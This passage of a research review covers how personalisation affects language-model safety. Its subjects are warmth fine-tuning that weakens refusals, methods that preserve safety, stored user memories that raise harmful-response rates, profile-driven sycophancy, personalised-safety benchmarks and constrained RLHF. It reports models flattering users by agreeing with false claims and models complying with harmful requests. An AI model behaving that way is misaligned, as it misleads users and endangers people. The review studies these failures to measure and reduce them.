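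Cheung and Yang found that warmth training can also weaken refusals. They fine-tuned four small models on EmpatheticDialogues, a public collection of sympathetic conversations. On 300 harmful instructions, compliance rose from 40.0% to 75.0% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 59.7% to 88.3% for Mistral-7B, and from 36.7% to 59.0% for SmolLM3-3B. It fell slightly for Llama-3.1-8B, which had started at 94.3% and so had little room to rise. When they instead used Ibrahim and colleagues' method of rewriting replies, compliance rose for only two of the four models. The effect on refusals therefore seems to depend on which warm conversations the developer uses.

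Cheung and Yang then tried to make the training data safer without adding any examples labelled as refusals. They rewrote the users' messages to be sceptical and blunt, and the assistant's replies to be warm and calming. All four models became safer than they were before fine-tuning, and their replies scored as warmer. This is promising for developers who want a friendly assistant, although one of the two safety tests counted any reply without refusal wording as harmful. In one of the paper's examples, the retrained model answers a request for torture instructions by saying that it isn't sure what the user means, which is safe but isn't a candid refusal.

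Developers can also reward excessive agreement without intending to. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The request didn't mention flattery, but the criteria for social harmony rewarded replies that avoid "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values, the researchers trained one copy of a small Llama model on criteria that emphasised the value and another on criteria for its opposite. The first group wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time on average, and the second group 36.9%. The researchers had picked values likely to make models agree wrongly, and 20 values chosen at random had mixed effects, so the experiment shows a possible cause of sycophancy rather than a typical one.

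### What preservation methods recover

The simplest way to preserve safety during further training is to mix safety examples into the new data. The training then minimises a weighted sum:

α · L(safety) + (1 − α) · L(task)

L(safety) is the loss on the safety examples, L(task) is the loss on the new data, and the developer sets the weight α between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues found that the best weight for one task could be a poor choice for another.

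They also tested four methods based on this sum. The least effective, SafeTune, mixes the two kinds of example. After 20 epochs on maths or database queries, it had prevented 8% to 35% of the rise in harmful replies that ordinary training caused. The most effective, DeepAlign, trains the model to recover after the first few words of a harmful answer, much like Qi and colleagues' proposed remedy for shallow refusals. It prevented 46% to 74% of the rise, but Llama's harmful-response rate still rose from 1.5% to 25.0% after training on database queries.

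SafeLoRA works on the weights instead. It compares the model's weights before and after its original post-training and treats the difference as the direction of safety. After fine-tuning, it adjusts any updates that depart too far from that direction. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared the most accurate version of each model without SafeLoRA and the most accurate version with it, so the two can differ in accuracy as well as safety. These four of their 16 combinations show how much the results varied:

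| Model and task | Ordinary fine-tuning: accuracy / harmful replies | SafeLoRA: accuracy / harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, maths | 68.5% / 6.9% | 67.8% / 3.2% |
| Qwen 4B, maths | 72.8% / 8.5% | 79.1% / 6.9% |
| Llama 8B, science with reasoning | 74.1% / 3.6% | 69.9% / 6.7% |
| Qwen 8B, science with reasoning | 77.7% / 5.7% | 75.9% / 9.7% |

On maths, SafeLoRA reduced harmful replies with little or no loss of accuracy, but on science both 8B models became less accurate and less safe. A developer would have to test the method on the intended task before relying on it.

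Zhang and colleagues propose a method that acts during training, called safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF). At each step, SPF removes the part of the proposed weight change that conflicts with safety. With a single safety direction, s, of length 1, and a proposed change, g, that points partly against it, the corrected change is:

g − (g · s)s

For example, if g is (3, −1) and s is (0, 1), the corrected change is (3, 0). The model still learns the part of the task that doesn't conflict with safety.

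Zhang and colleagues report that SPF maintains task performance and recovers nearly all of the model's original safety. They also found that one safety example was enough to estimate the main safety direction. If that holds generally, the method would need little enough computation to use on every customised model. But *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct* found that directions affecting safety also affect other behaviour, so removing them could block some useful learning. SafeLoRA relies on a similar idea and has had uneven results, which is a good reason to test SPF independently.

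### The same requests with and without memories

Adding memories to the prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't erase anything the model learned, but it can change the model's replies. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called PS-Bench to test this.

The researchers used conversation histories for ten fictional people, covering ordinary subjects such as work, hobbies and plans. Five memory systems stored information from these histories and retrieved three memories for each new request. They then gave five models the same 750 harmful requests with and without the memories. The requests came mainly from existing safety tests and covered eight categories, including self-harm, financial crime and hate speech. A judging model marked the replies and agreed with human annotators on 96.3% of a sample of 160.

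| Model | Harmful-response rate without memories | Lowest rate with memories | Highest rate with memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5% (A-Mem) | 29.3% (MemU) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8% (Mem0) | 29.7% (A-Mem) |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9% (Mem0) | 24.9% (MemU) |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0% (Mem0) | 22.2% (A-Mem) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4% (Mem0) | 30.9% (LDAgent) |

The average rate rose in all 25 combinations of model and memory system, although nobody had planted anything malicious in the memories. The increases ranged from 3.7 points, for GPT-4o-mini with Mem0, to 21.9 points, for DeepSeek-V3.2 with LDAgent.

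Guo and colleagues argue that systems that store detailed episodes, such as A-Mem and MemOS, do more damage than Mem0, which stores abstract summaries. Their results mostly support the claim about Mem0, which had the lowest rate on four models, though A-Mem did better on GPT-4o. The rest of the ranking varies by model. A-Mem was worst on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B but second best on Qwen3-235B, and LDAgent was worst on DeepSeek-V3.2 but second best on Qwen3-8B. A developer can't use these rankings to choose a safe memory system without testing it on the model that will use it.

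The amount of information about the user had a more consistent effect. For GPT-4o-mini with LDAgent, the harmful-response rate rose from 25.1% with one memory to 31.2% with ten. Adding a written description of the user's personality to three memories raised the rate from 28.1% to 33.6%.

Some of the requests are closer to disputed opinions than to dangerous requests, such as a remark that people should eat their dead pets. The absolute rates therefore depend on what the researchers counted as dangerous. The comparison between the two conditions depends less on that choice because both used the same requests.

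### How harmless memories can excuse a harmful request

The researchers call the failure *intent legitimation*. A harmless fact about the user leads the model to assume a harmless purpose and answer a request it would otherwise refuse. In their main example, the assistant remembers that a user called Audrey goes hiking, mistakes a malicious request for a question about campfires, and gives detailed instructions.

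A model can sometimes correctly infer a user's intent from what it remembers about them. Suppose an ambiguous question about lighting a large fire is equally likely to come from a camper and an arsonist, and campers are four times as likely as arsonists to have talked about hiking. Remembering that the user talked about hiking then lowers the chance that they are an arsonist from 50% to 20%. This reasoning fails when the request itself makes the harmful purpose clear, because a person's hobbies can't make such a request acceptable.

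To test the explanation, Guo and colleagues added harmless conversations about depression, disease, money troubles, loneliness or irritability to some of the histories. Harmful replies increased mainly in the categories that matched the added theme, and stayed level or fell in most others. The content of the memories therefore matters, not just the length of the prompt. Adding memories also moved Qwen3-8B's internal representation of harmful requests closer to that of harmless ones.

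Matching themes can't be the whole explanation. In the main experiment, GPT-4o's harmful replies to hate-speech requests rose by 13 to 17 points when it was given memories of everyday life, which have no obvious connection to hate speech. The personal setting may make a model more compliant in general. A condition with equally long but irrelevant memories would have helped to separate the two effects, but the main experiment didn't include one.

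Requests for private information were an exception. They didn't consistently get more harmful replies, because the original histories contained no addresses, telephone numbers or similar details for the assistant to reveal. When the researchers added invented details, GPT-4o's rate of harmful replies with A-Mem rose from 7.4% to 26.8%. But in the paper's example, a user asks the assistant to confirm the user's own address for a form. Whether answering is harmful depends on who is typing, and many users would find the answer useful.

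The researchers also wrote 1,986 harmful requests to fit particular users' lives. With Qwen3-235B, memories raised the average rate of harmful responses to these requests from 11.4% to 25.4%. Guo and colleagues suggest that emotionally dependent users are at greater risk, and point to Deborah, a bereaved user who relies heavily on the assistant. Her requests had the highest rate with MemOS, 40.8%, but the rate rose slightly more for another user, James. The test used ten fictional users with different requests for each, so it is weak evidence about who is most at risk.

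### Checking the memories before answering

Guo and colleagues also tested a safeguard that needs no training. Before answering, the system prompts a model to identify which retrieved memories could make the request seem more acceptable. It then leaves the memories in the prompt and adds a short reminder not to use personal information to excuse an unsafe request.

With GPT-4o-mini, the reminder reduced the harmful-response rate from 28.7% to 19.6% for MemOS, from 28.5% to 19.4% for MemU, and from 29.7% to 24.1% for A-Mem. The rate without any memories was 23.1%, so the reminder more than reversed the increase in two of the three systems. It may have made the model more cautious about everything, instead of correcting only the effect of the memories. Giving a similar reminder to the model without memories could test this.

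The safeguard's effect on usefulness varied. On questions about past conversations, MemOS and MemU scored about the same with the safeguard as without it. A-Mem's score fell from 30.0 to either 24.4 or 21.2; two tables in the paper give different figures.

That test doesn't measure over-refusal, which is a serious concern here. The instructions for writing the reminder include expressions of psychological distress and hopelessness among the reasons to refuse to engage. A person recovering from an eating disorder who says they had a terrible day could therefore get a refusal first, when they need a supportive reply. A developer could keep the check and rewrite that instruction, but would then have to measure the safety benefit again.

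### Agreeing with a user who is wrong

User information can also make a model agree too readily, which is called *sycophancy*. This differs from serving a preference. Suppose the user who likes blunt answers believes that drinking enough water makes a ten-day fast safe for anyone. An assistant that replies "No, it doesn't" serves the preference and corrects the belief. One that replies "Yes, just drink plenty" is equally blunt, but it treats a factual mistake as a preference.

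Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) studied this with real users in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges used a chatbot for their ordinary questions, making an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice, with and without information from these conversations, and measured how often the models failed to point out any wrongdoing by the person asking.

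A memory profile, which summarises what the system knows about the user, raised this kind of agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1, though the full conversations raised Llama's agreement by 25%. Conversations that didn't come from any user also raised agreement, by 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so some of the increase doesn't depend on knowing the user.

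In a separate test, participants rated how far political explanations reflected their own views. The explanations moved towards a participant's views, by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale, only when the model could infer those views accurately. This shift could help someone who wants an explanation in familiar terms, but could be a fault for someone who wants to know how the other side sees the issue.

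Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated justified from unjustified agreement more carefully. They wrote 3,298 messages for fictional users, labelled whether the claim in each deserved agreement, and counted only the cases where a model failed to challenge a claim it should have challenged. Across 14 models, placing the user's own profile directly before the message raised the rate of these failures by 7.0 percentage points. Another user's profile made little difference, and a long conversation about science and programming lowered the rate by 1.5 points. The match between the profile and the user therefore seems to matter more than the extra text.

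The effect was weaker when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. With 32,000 tokens of science and programming in between, the rate was only 2.4 points above the baseline. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore suggest that developers could reduce the problem by leaving the profile out when a user asks for a fact. Even without a profile, the models wrongly agreed much more often with users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement (34.2%) than with those who seemed open to it (14.0%).

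A system that learns from a user's choices could pick up a habit of agreeing if people usually choose replies that agree with them. Evidence from pooled datasets suggests that this preference is modest. In three collections of human judgements, people chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and much of the difference came from cases where agreement was appropriate. These averages are a poor guide to any one person's choices, and a user who always rewards agreement could still teach a personalised system to flatter them.

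### Models released in 2026

A matching profile increased unjustified agreement in all 14 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested, but the effect varied widely, from 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini, released in 2024, to 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The small effect in Claude Opus 4.6 and the lack of a significant change in GPT 5.1 show that a model can use information about a person without becoming noticeably more sycophantic. The tests used fictional users and messages written to provoke agreement, so they don't show how often the problem occurs in real use.

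The evidence on harmful requests is older, since all five models in PS-Bench date from 2024 or 2025. Newer models often start with a much lower rate of harmful replies, which could make the same weakness harder to see. For GPT-4o with MemU, memories multiplied the odds of a harmful reply by about 2.4. The same effect on a model that gave harmful replies to 1% of requests would raise its rate by only about 1.4 percentage points, to 2.4%, but would more than double the number of harmful replies.

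A model that starts with a lower rate of harmful replies can still have a larger increase when it is given memories of the user. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave fewer harmful replies than GPT-4o without memories, but more with LDAgent's memories. A developer who compares the two models only without user information could therefore choose the one that is less safe in a product with memory.

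## Does knowing the user make replies safer?

Information about a user can lead a model to answer harmful requests, but it can also help the model protect the user, because some replies are dangerous only to certain people. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (Kim et al., 2025) gives the example of someone who asks how long a person can go without eating. The answer would be harmless to most people but could harm someone with anorexia. Similarly, an agent that buys beer for anyone who asks will also buy it for a pregnant user or someone with alcohol use disorder.

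A single standard has to treat all these people alike. Suppose 2 in every 100 people who ask a certain question are at risk, and an answer does each of them 20 points of harm but gives everyone else 1 point of benefit. Answering everyone produces 98 points of benefit and 40 of harm, so a developer with one rule should answer, even though this harms the two people at risk. If the harm were 100 points each, the developer should refuse, and the other 98 would lose a useful answer. A model that could tell the two groups apart could answer the 98 and handle the other two differently.

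### Scoring replies to vulnerable users

Wu, Sun and colleagues tested how much this kind of information helps in *Personalized Safety in LLMs* (NeurIPS 2025). Their benchmark, PENGUIN, has 14,000 scenarios in seven areas: health, money, careers, education, relationships, social life and life decisions. Half come from Reddit posts, and the other half were written with help from GPT-4o. Each scenario pairs a question with a profile of up to ten facts about the user, including age, job, finances, mental health, current emotions and any history of self-harm. Six models answered each question with and without the profile.

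GPT-4o then scored every reply from 1 to 5 on three measures, and the researchers averaged the results:

- *Risk sensitivity* is how well the reply recognises and deals with dangers in the user's situation.
- *Emotional empathy* is how well it responds to the user's feelings.
- *User-specific alignment* is how closely it fits the user's circumstances.

In one scenario, a 22-year-old student with depression and a history of self-harm has just been through a painful breakup and asks whether the assistant believes in an afterlife. Without her profile, the assistant gave a neutral summary of religious and scientific views, which scored 1.67. With the profile, it acknowledged her pain and urged her to talk to a therapist or someone else she trusted, and this reply scored 4.00.

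Across all scenarios, profiles raised the average score from 2.79 to 4.00, which Wu and colleagues report as a 43.2% improvement. That percentage depends on the scale starting at 1. On a scale from 0 to 4, the same change would be a 68% improvement, so the gain of 1.21 points is easier to interpret.

Part of the gain comes from how the researchers defined safety. A completely generic reply gets the lowest score for user-specific alignment, and a model without the profile can hardly write anything else. That measure alone could raise the average by up to 1.33 points, more than the whole observed gain. But risk sensitivity also improved for all six models, so the profiles did more than make replies sound personal.

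People also rated 350 of the cases, and GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.92 with theirs. Agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.688. The human raters used the same three measures and also saw the full profiles, so this shows that GPT-4o applied the scale much as they did, but not that a high-scoring reply would keep a real person safer.

One of the paper's examples suggests that a reply can score well and still put off the user. A widowed man with gambling debts, severe depression and a history of self-harm asks how to find motivation for new hobbies in later life. The reply written with his profile scored 4.33, although it calls him "the user" and recites his depression and self-harm history. Someone who had asked only about hobbies might find that alarming and stop using the assistant.

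### Asking before answering

Real assistants rarely start with so much information. Even on Reddit forums where people ask for help with serious problems, only about 0.4% of the posts revealed at least seven of the ten facts. Wu and colleagues therefore built RAISE, a system that asks the user for the most useful facts before it answers.

RAISE does not require training the model. In advance, it uses Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that tries many sequences and concentrates on the promising ones, to find a good order of questions for each of many sample requests. When a new request arrives, RAISE finds similar sample requests and shows the model their question orders as examples. The model then asks the user for one fact at a time, rates how complete its information about the user's background is after each answer, and replies once it has enough.

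The table shows the average scores without any user information, with questions but no planned order, and with the full system.

| Model | No information | Questions only | Full RAISE | Questions asked by RAISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 2.64 | 3.06 | 3.07 | 1.35 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.55 | 3.07 | 3.22 | 3.37 |
| GPT-4o | 2.94 | 3.66 | 3.83 | 1.75 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.75 | 3.81 | 3.91 | 2.60 |
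| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.15 | 3.55 | 4.06 | 2.06 |
| QwQ-32B | 3.13 | 4.22 | 4.55 | 4.98 |
| Average | 2.86 | 3.56 | 3.77 | 2.7 |

The paper's abstract describes the improvement as "up to 31.6%", but that is the average for the six models. Individual gains ranged from about 16% for DeepSeek to 45% for QwQ. Roughly three quarters of the average gain came from asking questions at all, and asking them in a planned order added the rest. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit from a much simpler system that asks a question or two when a request looks sensitive.

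Which facts the model is given also matters. When Wu and colleagues supplied one fact at a time, giving the model the user's emotional state or mental health improved scores far more than giving it most of the other facts. But always supplying the same three facts (emotions, mental health and self-harm history) did worse than choosing the best three for each scenario. The size of that advantage is uncertain, because the researchers picked the best of 120 combinations using the same scores they reported, which favours combinations that scored well by luck.

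### When models have the information but ignore it

U-SafeBench, a benchmark by In and colleagues, is a stricter test of whether a model refuses requests that are dangerous for the particular user it has been told about. It contains 157 profiles based on medical conditions or criminal records, and 1,507 requests that are acceptable from most people but count as harmful from someone with the given profile. Another 429 requests come with an ordinary profile, such as a healthy adult with no criminal record, and the model should fulfil them.

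The safety score is the share of harmful requests the model refuses, and the helpfulness score is the share of ordinary requests it fulfils. Llama-3.1-8B classified each reply as a refusal or not, and its labels matched human judgments in 92 of 100 sampled cases. The 18 models refused only 18.6% of the harmful requests on average, although every request came with the user's profile. They fulfilled 81.6% of the ordinary ones.

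The models were much safer on questions, with an average safety score of 43.1%, than on agent tasks, where they averaged 9.9%. Many of the agent tasks are simple shopping requests for products unsuitable for the user's condition. Nothing in the wording sounds dangerous, so the model has to connect the product with the user's profile itself.

In and colleagues tried to help models make that connection in two steps. The model first writes guidelines on what it should avoid for this user, then answers the request with those guidelines in view. They tested this on 15 of the models, leaving out three that only classify harmful content. These are some of the results:

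| Model | Safety before | Safety after | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.8% | 83.5% | 69.5% | 74.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 46.2% | 39.7% | 64.3% | 67.1% |
| GPT-4o | 31.9% | 48.0% | 80.0% | 75.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.4% | 40.0% | 94.9% | 91.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.3% | 10.5% | 86.2% | 84.6% |
| Average of 15 | 21.3% | 28.0% | 79.8% | 77.9% |

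The remedy worked well for some of the stronger models but made four of the 15 less safe. Without the remedy, adding a short instruction that discouraged refusals cut the average safety score from 21.3% to 8.9%.

These scores may understate the models' safety because the benchmark accepts only a refusal. A model could fail even if it answered the question about going without food with general information and then encouraged the user to contact their doctor. The researchers also cut replies off at 100 tokens, so the judge would miss a warning that came later.

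A more serious problem is that a model could get a perfect score by discriminating. All the harmful requests come from people with a medical condition or a criminal record, and the ordinary ones come from people with neither. A model that refused everything from the first group and fulfilled everything from the second would score 100% on both measures. To detect this, the benchmark would need harmless requests from the first group, such as someone with depression asking for a train timetable.

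Some of the labels are also debatable. In one example, someone with depression wants to buy the ingredients for a margarita, and the model is supposed to refuse. Alcohol can worsen depression, but many adults with depression would expect to make that decision themselves.

The models in both benchmarks are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current assistants. But the two studies show that a model can have the right information about a user and still not use it well. PENGUIN's models gave safer replies when they received a user profile, while most models in U-SafeBench received one and still complied with requests that were unsafe for that user.

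### Recommendations that respect a phobia

Developers can also train a model to use this information, as Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) did in *SafeCRS* for assistants that recommend films and games. In their example, a user wants a film for an eight-year-old girl. It should show a woman fighting monsters, but the user also mentions a severe phobia of guns and worries about gore. *Coraline* is a better choice than *Resident Evil*, which matches the requested plot but ignores these concerns.

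The system gets its information from the conversation. To build the training data, a language model read requests from Reddit and matched each to one of 20 sensitivities for films or 10 for games, such as an aversion to gore or a need for child-friendly content. The researchers then calculated each film's risk for someone with that sensitivity:

risk = (w₁s₁ + … + w₅s₅) / 3(w₁ + … + w₅)

Here s₁ to s₅ are the film's ratings from 0 to 3 for sex, violence, profanity, drugs and frightening scenes, taken from IMDb. The weights, w₁ to w₅, show how much each rating matters for the sensitivity. Suppose an aversion to gore has a weight of 2 for violence, 1 for frightening scenes and 0 for the rest. A film rated 3 for violence and 1 for frightening scenes then has a risk of 7/9, or 0.78. The system treats a risk of 0.66 or more as unsafe. Community warnings about specific content, such as the death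 of an animal, raise the risk to 1.

The model first learns from examples to identify the user's sensitivity, explain which titles it is removing, and list the rest. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for listing exactly ten titles and for matching the recommendations people gave on Reddit. It also penalises unsafe titles, especially near the top of the list. Matches are rare, so the researchers put the rewards on a common scale before adding them. Otherwise the model could score well by avoiding unsafe films without finding good ones.

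The version based on Llama-3.1-8B broke the user's limits in 1.2% of its top five film recommendations, compared with 35.1% for GPT-5.2. It was slightly worse at finding suitable films. Its top ten included 11.1% of the titles people had recommended, compared with 13.8% for GPT-5.2. Most of the safety gain came from the first stage, which cut violations from 21.8% to 2.2%.

None of the systems Hao and colleagues used for comparison had a safety mechanism, so part of the gap comes from simply having one. A developer could instead look up GPT-5.2's suggestions in the same database and delete the unsafe ones, which would bring measured violations to zero by definition. The useful comparison would be between the numbers of good recommendations each approach keeps.

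People who checked the data agreed with the sensitivity assigned to the user in 93.3% of the 50 cases they examined. But the films the researchers had kept as correct answers respected that sensitivity in only 74% of cases, so the database omits some problems that people notice. In a separate check, people found violations in fewer than 0.5% of the recommendations from two versions of the system. They didn't rate GPT-5.2's recommendations, so this check can't confirm the size of the improvement.

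### Images for strict and permissive users

In *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained image generators to follow each user's limits. They created 1,000 simulated users by combining attributes such as age, gender, religion and health. GPT-4.1-mini then guessed which of seven kinds of content, including violence, sexuality and shocking images, each user would allow or ban. Three other kinds, including illegal content, were banned for everyone.

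For each sensitive subject, the researchers generated a harmful image and a safe one. In training, the preferred image was the safe one for users who ban the subject and the harmful one for users who allow it. They trained on these pairs using a form of DPO for image generators. The original model stays frozen, and a small added network takes a list of numbers describing the user as input. The method needs only 16 kilobytes of storage per user and makes generation about 6% slower.

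The table shows results for SDXL, an openly available image generator. The unsafe rate comes from automatic classifiers. Higher scores for visual appeal and match to the request are better.

| Version | Unsafe rate | Visual appeal | Match to the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.0% | 5.90 | 36.0 |
| SafetyDPO, one standard for everyone | 46.5% | 5.37 | 36.1 |
| Personalised, most permissive user | 39.0% | 6.05 | 36.4 |
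| Personalised, strictest user | 9.6% | 5.51 | 34.3 |

The strictest user gets far fewer unsafe images, but this user's images look worse and follow the request less closely. The permissive user gets better-looking images than the original model produces. Lei and colleagues attribute this to relaxing overcautious limits, but the permissive version produces fewer unsafe images than either the original model or SafetyDPO. The better quality could come from the extra training, and the result doesn't show that permissive users regained content they had been denied.

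GPT-4.1-mini judged whether images respected each user's limits. The personalised model's images passed 68.4% of the time, compared with 57.2% for the best alternative, which rewrote the prompt for each user. For users who were not in the training data, the personalised model's images passed 65.2% of the time. These are clear gains, but about a third of its images still failed, and all the users were simulated.

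### Protecting a user and refusing a request

Guo and colleagues found that memories raised the rate of harmful replies in every combination of model and memory system they tested. Their study measured something different from the studies that found protective effects, so the results don't necessarily conflict. PENGUIN and U-SafeBench mostly use requests that would be acceptable from most people, and test whether a model protects someone for whom they are dangerous. Guo and colleagues mainly used requests that a model should refuse from anyone, and tested whether personal details weakened the refusal.

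GPT-4o appears in both kinds of test. Its average score in PENGUIN rose from 2.94 to 3.83 when RAISE gathered information about the user. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, memories raised its harmful-response rate by at least 10 percentage points. The studies supplied the information in different ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it shows that the same model can improve on the first kind of test and get worse on the second.

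Serious facts about a user, and not only trivial ones such as hobbies, can make a model less careful. Mental health was among the most useful facts in PENGUIN, yet conversations about depression increased harmful replies to related requests in tests by Guo and colleagues. Knowing about someone's depression may make a model more sympathetic and accommodating in general, which helps when the person asks about hobbies but can be dangerous when they ask for help with self-harm.

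A combined safety score could hide an increase in one type of harmful reply. Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 ordinary questions from vulnerable users and 1,000 requests that it should refuse no matter who asks. Adding user information cuts dangerous replies to the questions from 300 to 100 but raises harmful replies to the requests from 100 to 200. The total falls from 400 to 300, so the assistant looks safer even though it now fulfils twice as many harmful requests. Developers should therefore run both tests on the same system, with the same user information, and report the results separately.

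Guo and colleagues suggest defences that adapt to each user's level of risk. But these defences depend on identifying which users are vulnerable, and that identification can be wrong.

### Wrong guesses about users

In and colleagues gave each model the correct profile, and they suggest that future systems could infer one from earlier conversations. *PSG-Agent* (2025) describes a safeguard that infers a profile from the user's request and chat history, then gives the request a risk score from 0 to 100. Depending on the score, it allows the request, allows it with safeguards, refuses but offers an alternative, or refuses outright. It also sets safety criteria for that user that apply while the agent works, so a wrong profile can affect every later step.

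Even an accurate system will raise many false alarms when few users are at risk. Suppose 200 of 10,000 people who ask about fasting have an eating disorder, and the system correctly identifies 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It flags 180 people who are at risk and 490 who are not, so 73% of those it flags are false alarms. An athlete could easily be wrongly flagged, since people who train hard and people with eating disorders may both talk a lot about weight and food.

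The harm from these mistakes depends on what the system does next. If it refuses, 490 people lose information they could have used safely. If it asks a gentle question or leaves out a numerical target, the mistake does them little harm. The 20 people it misses may be worse off if the developer has made the default answer franker on the assumption that the system will catch everyone at risk. A cautious default therefore still matters when the model has no information about the user or has classified them as safe.

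### Stereotypes and private facts

Some wrong guesses affect whole groups. In the image study, GPT-4.1-mini inferred what users would tolerate partly from their age, gender and religion. A model trained on those guesses could give a religious user stricter images than they want because of a generalization about religious people. Criminal records raise the same problem. U-SafeBench requires a model to refuse to tell anyone with an arson conviction how to start a fire quickly, including someone who served their sentence years ago and is now going camping.

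Lei and colleagues warn about stereotyping and recommend letting users set their own limits instead of inferring them. Their results support this. Versions of an older image model trained only on demographic profiles respected users' limits 38.4% of the time, compared with 51.2% for versions trained only on lists of allowed and banned content. Combining the two raised the rate to 64.3%, so the profiles helped, but less than direct statements of what users wanted.

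Privacy is harder to protect, because the facts that help most are often the ones people least want to share. RAISE treats every question as an equal burden on the user, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Most people would tell an assistant their age more readily than their history of self-harm. Some would lie or leave, and the benchmark can't show how many, because the answers come from stored profiles. A record of a user's vulnerabilities could also help someone exploit them. In and colleagues warn that their dataset could be used to train models that tailor harmful replies to particular people.

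An assistant doesn't always need to know why a user is at risk. The person recovering from an eating disorder could tell it never to give them fasting targets or calorie counts, without mentioning the disorder. That instruction reveals less than a diagnosis and leaves less room for stereotyping. It also gives the model a specific rule to follow if the user later asks for a number. But it protects only people who recognise the risk and think to set the rule beforehand.

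## Can shared limits and personal preferences work in one system?

A person recovering from an eating disorder can tell an assistant never to give them fasting targets. But developers have to set some limits themselves, because someone who wants bomb-making instructions won't ask the assistant to withhold them. An assistant that serves individuals therefore has to consider both how much the user would like a reply and whether the reply breaks a limit that applies to everyone.

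One design gives each of these its own score. The reward, r(x, y, u), estimates how much user u would value reply y to request x. The harm cost, c(x, y), estimates how harmful the reply is, and all users share it. The developer then looks for the policy that maximises:

E[r(x, y, u)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), subject to c(x, y) ≤ τ for every reply

The first part is the usual training objective with a personal reward, which could come from any of the methods for learning a user's tastes. The new part is τ, the highest level of harm that the developer permits. A user's tastes affect only which of the permitted replies they get.

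### Why a penalty is weaker than a cap

A developer could instead subtract a fixed multiple of the harm cost from the reward. This is simpler to train and often gives the same result, but it can fail when a user's preference is strong. Suppose the cap is 0.2 and the model is choosing between two replies:

| Reply | Harm cost | Value to first user | Value to second user |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 9 | 12 |
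| B | 0.1 | 7 | 7 |

Subtracting 5 times the harm cost takes 3 points off A and half a point off B. For the first user, A then scores 6 and B scores 6.5, so B is the best reply. For the second user, A scores 9 and B still scores 6.5, so A is the best reply, although its harm cost is three times the cap. The cap rules out A before the values are compared, so both users get B.

A bigger penalty only moves the problem to users with stronger preferences. Any multiple above 10 would give the second user B, but someone who valued A at 20 would still get A unless the multiple was above 26. If the developer limits rewards, some multiple will be large enough for everyone, but that multiple may distort choices between permitted replies. Suppose a reply C has a harm cost of 0.15, and a user values it at 10 and B at 7. Both replies are within the harm cap, so the user should get C. With a multiple of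 100, C scores −5 and B scores −3, so the user gets B because of a tiny difference in harm.

### Safe RLHF and the average reply

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) introduced the constrained form to language model training in *Safe RLHF* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). They didn't want annotators to have to weigh helpfulness against harm in a single judgement. When someone asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a full answer is more helpful and a refusal is less harmful, and an overall ranking doesn't show which of these the annotator had in mind.

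Their annotators marked each reply as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, then ranked pairs of replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Agreement between annotators was 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The safety labels set the zero point of the cost scale, so that harmful replies should score above zero and harmless ones below it.

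Dai and colleagues started from a cap on every reply, c(x, y) ≤ 0. They found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, because a model can produce so many different replies, and replaced it with a cap on the average:

E[c(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

The developer uses d to make the limit stricter or looser. During training, the method subtracts λ times the left-hand side from the expected reward. The weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, rises while the average cost is too high and falls once it is within the limit. Safe RLHF therefore still uses a penalty, but adjusts its size during training. In tests of seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, the extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced but did worse than the adjustable weight.

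After three rounds of this training, annotators judged 2.45% of replies harmful, down from 53.08% for the starting model, Alpaca-7B, and replies also became more helpful. These gains can't all be attributed to the constraint, because each round added new human judgements, and from the second round researchers attacked the model and added the successful prompts to its training. Alpaca-7B is also a weak model by current standards, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

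### How an average hides harmful replies

A limit on average cost lets very safe replies offset unsafe ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this *safety compensation*. In the paper's example, one reply has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5. The average of −2.5 meets the limit, but the second reply is still unsafe.

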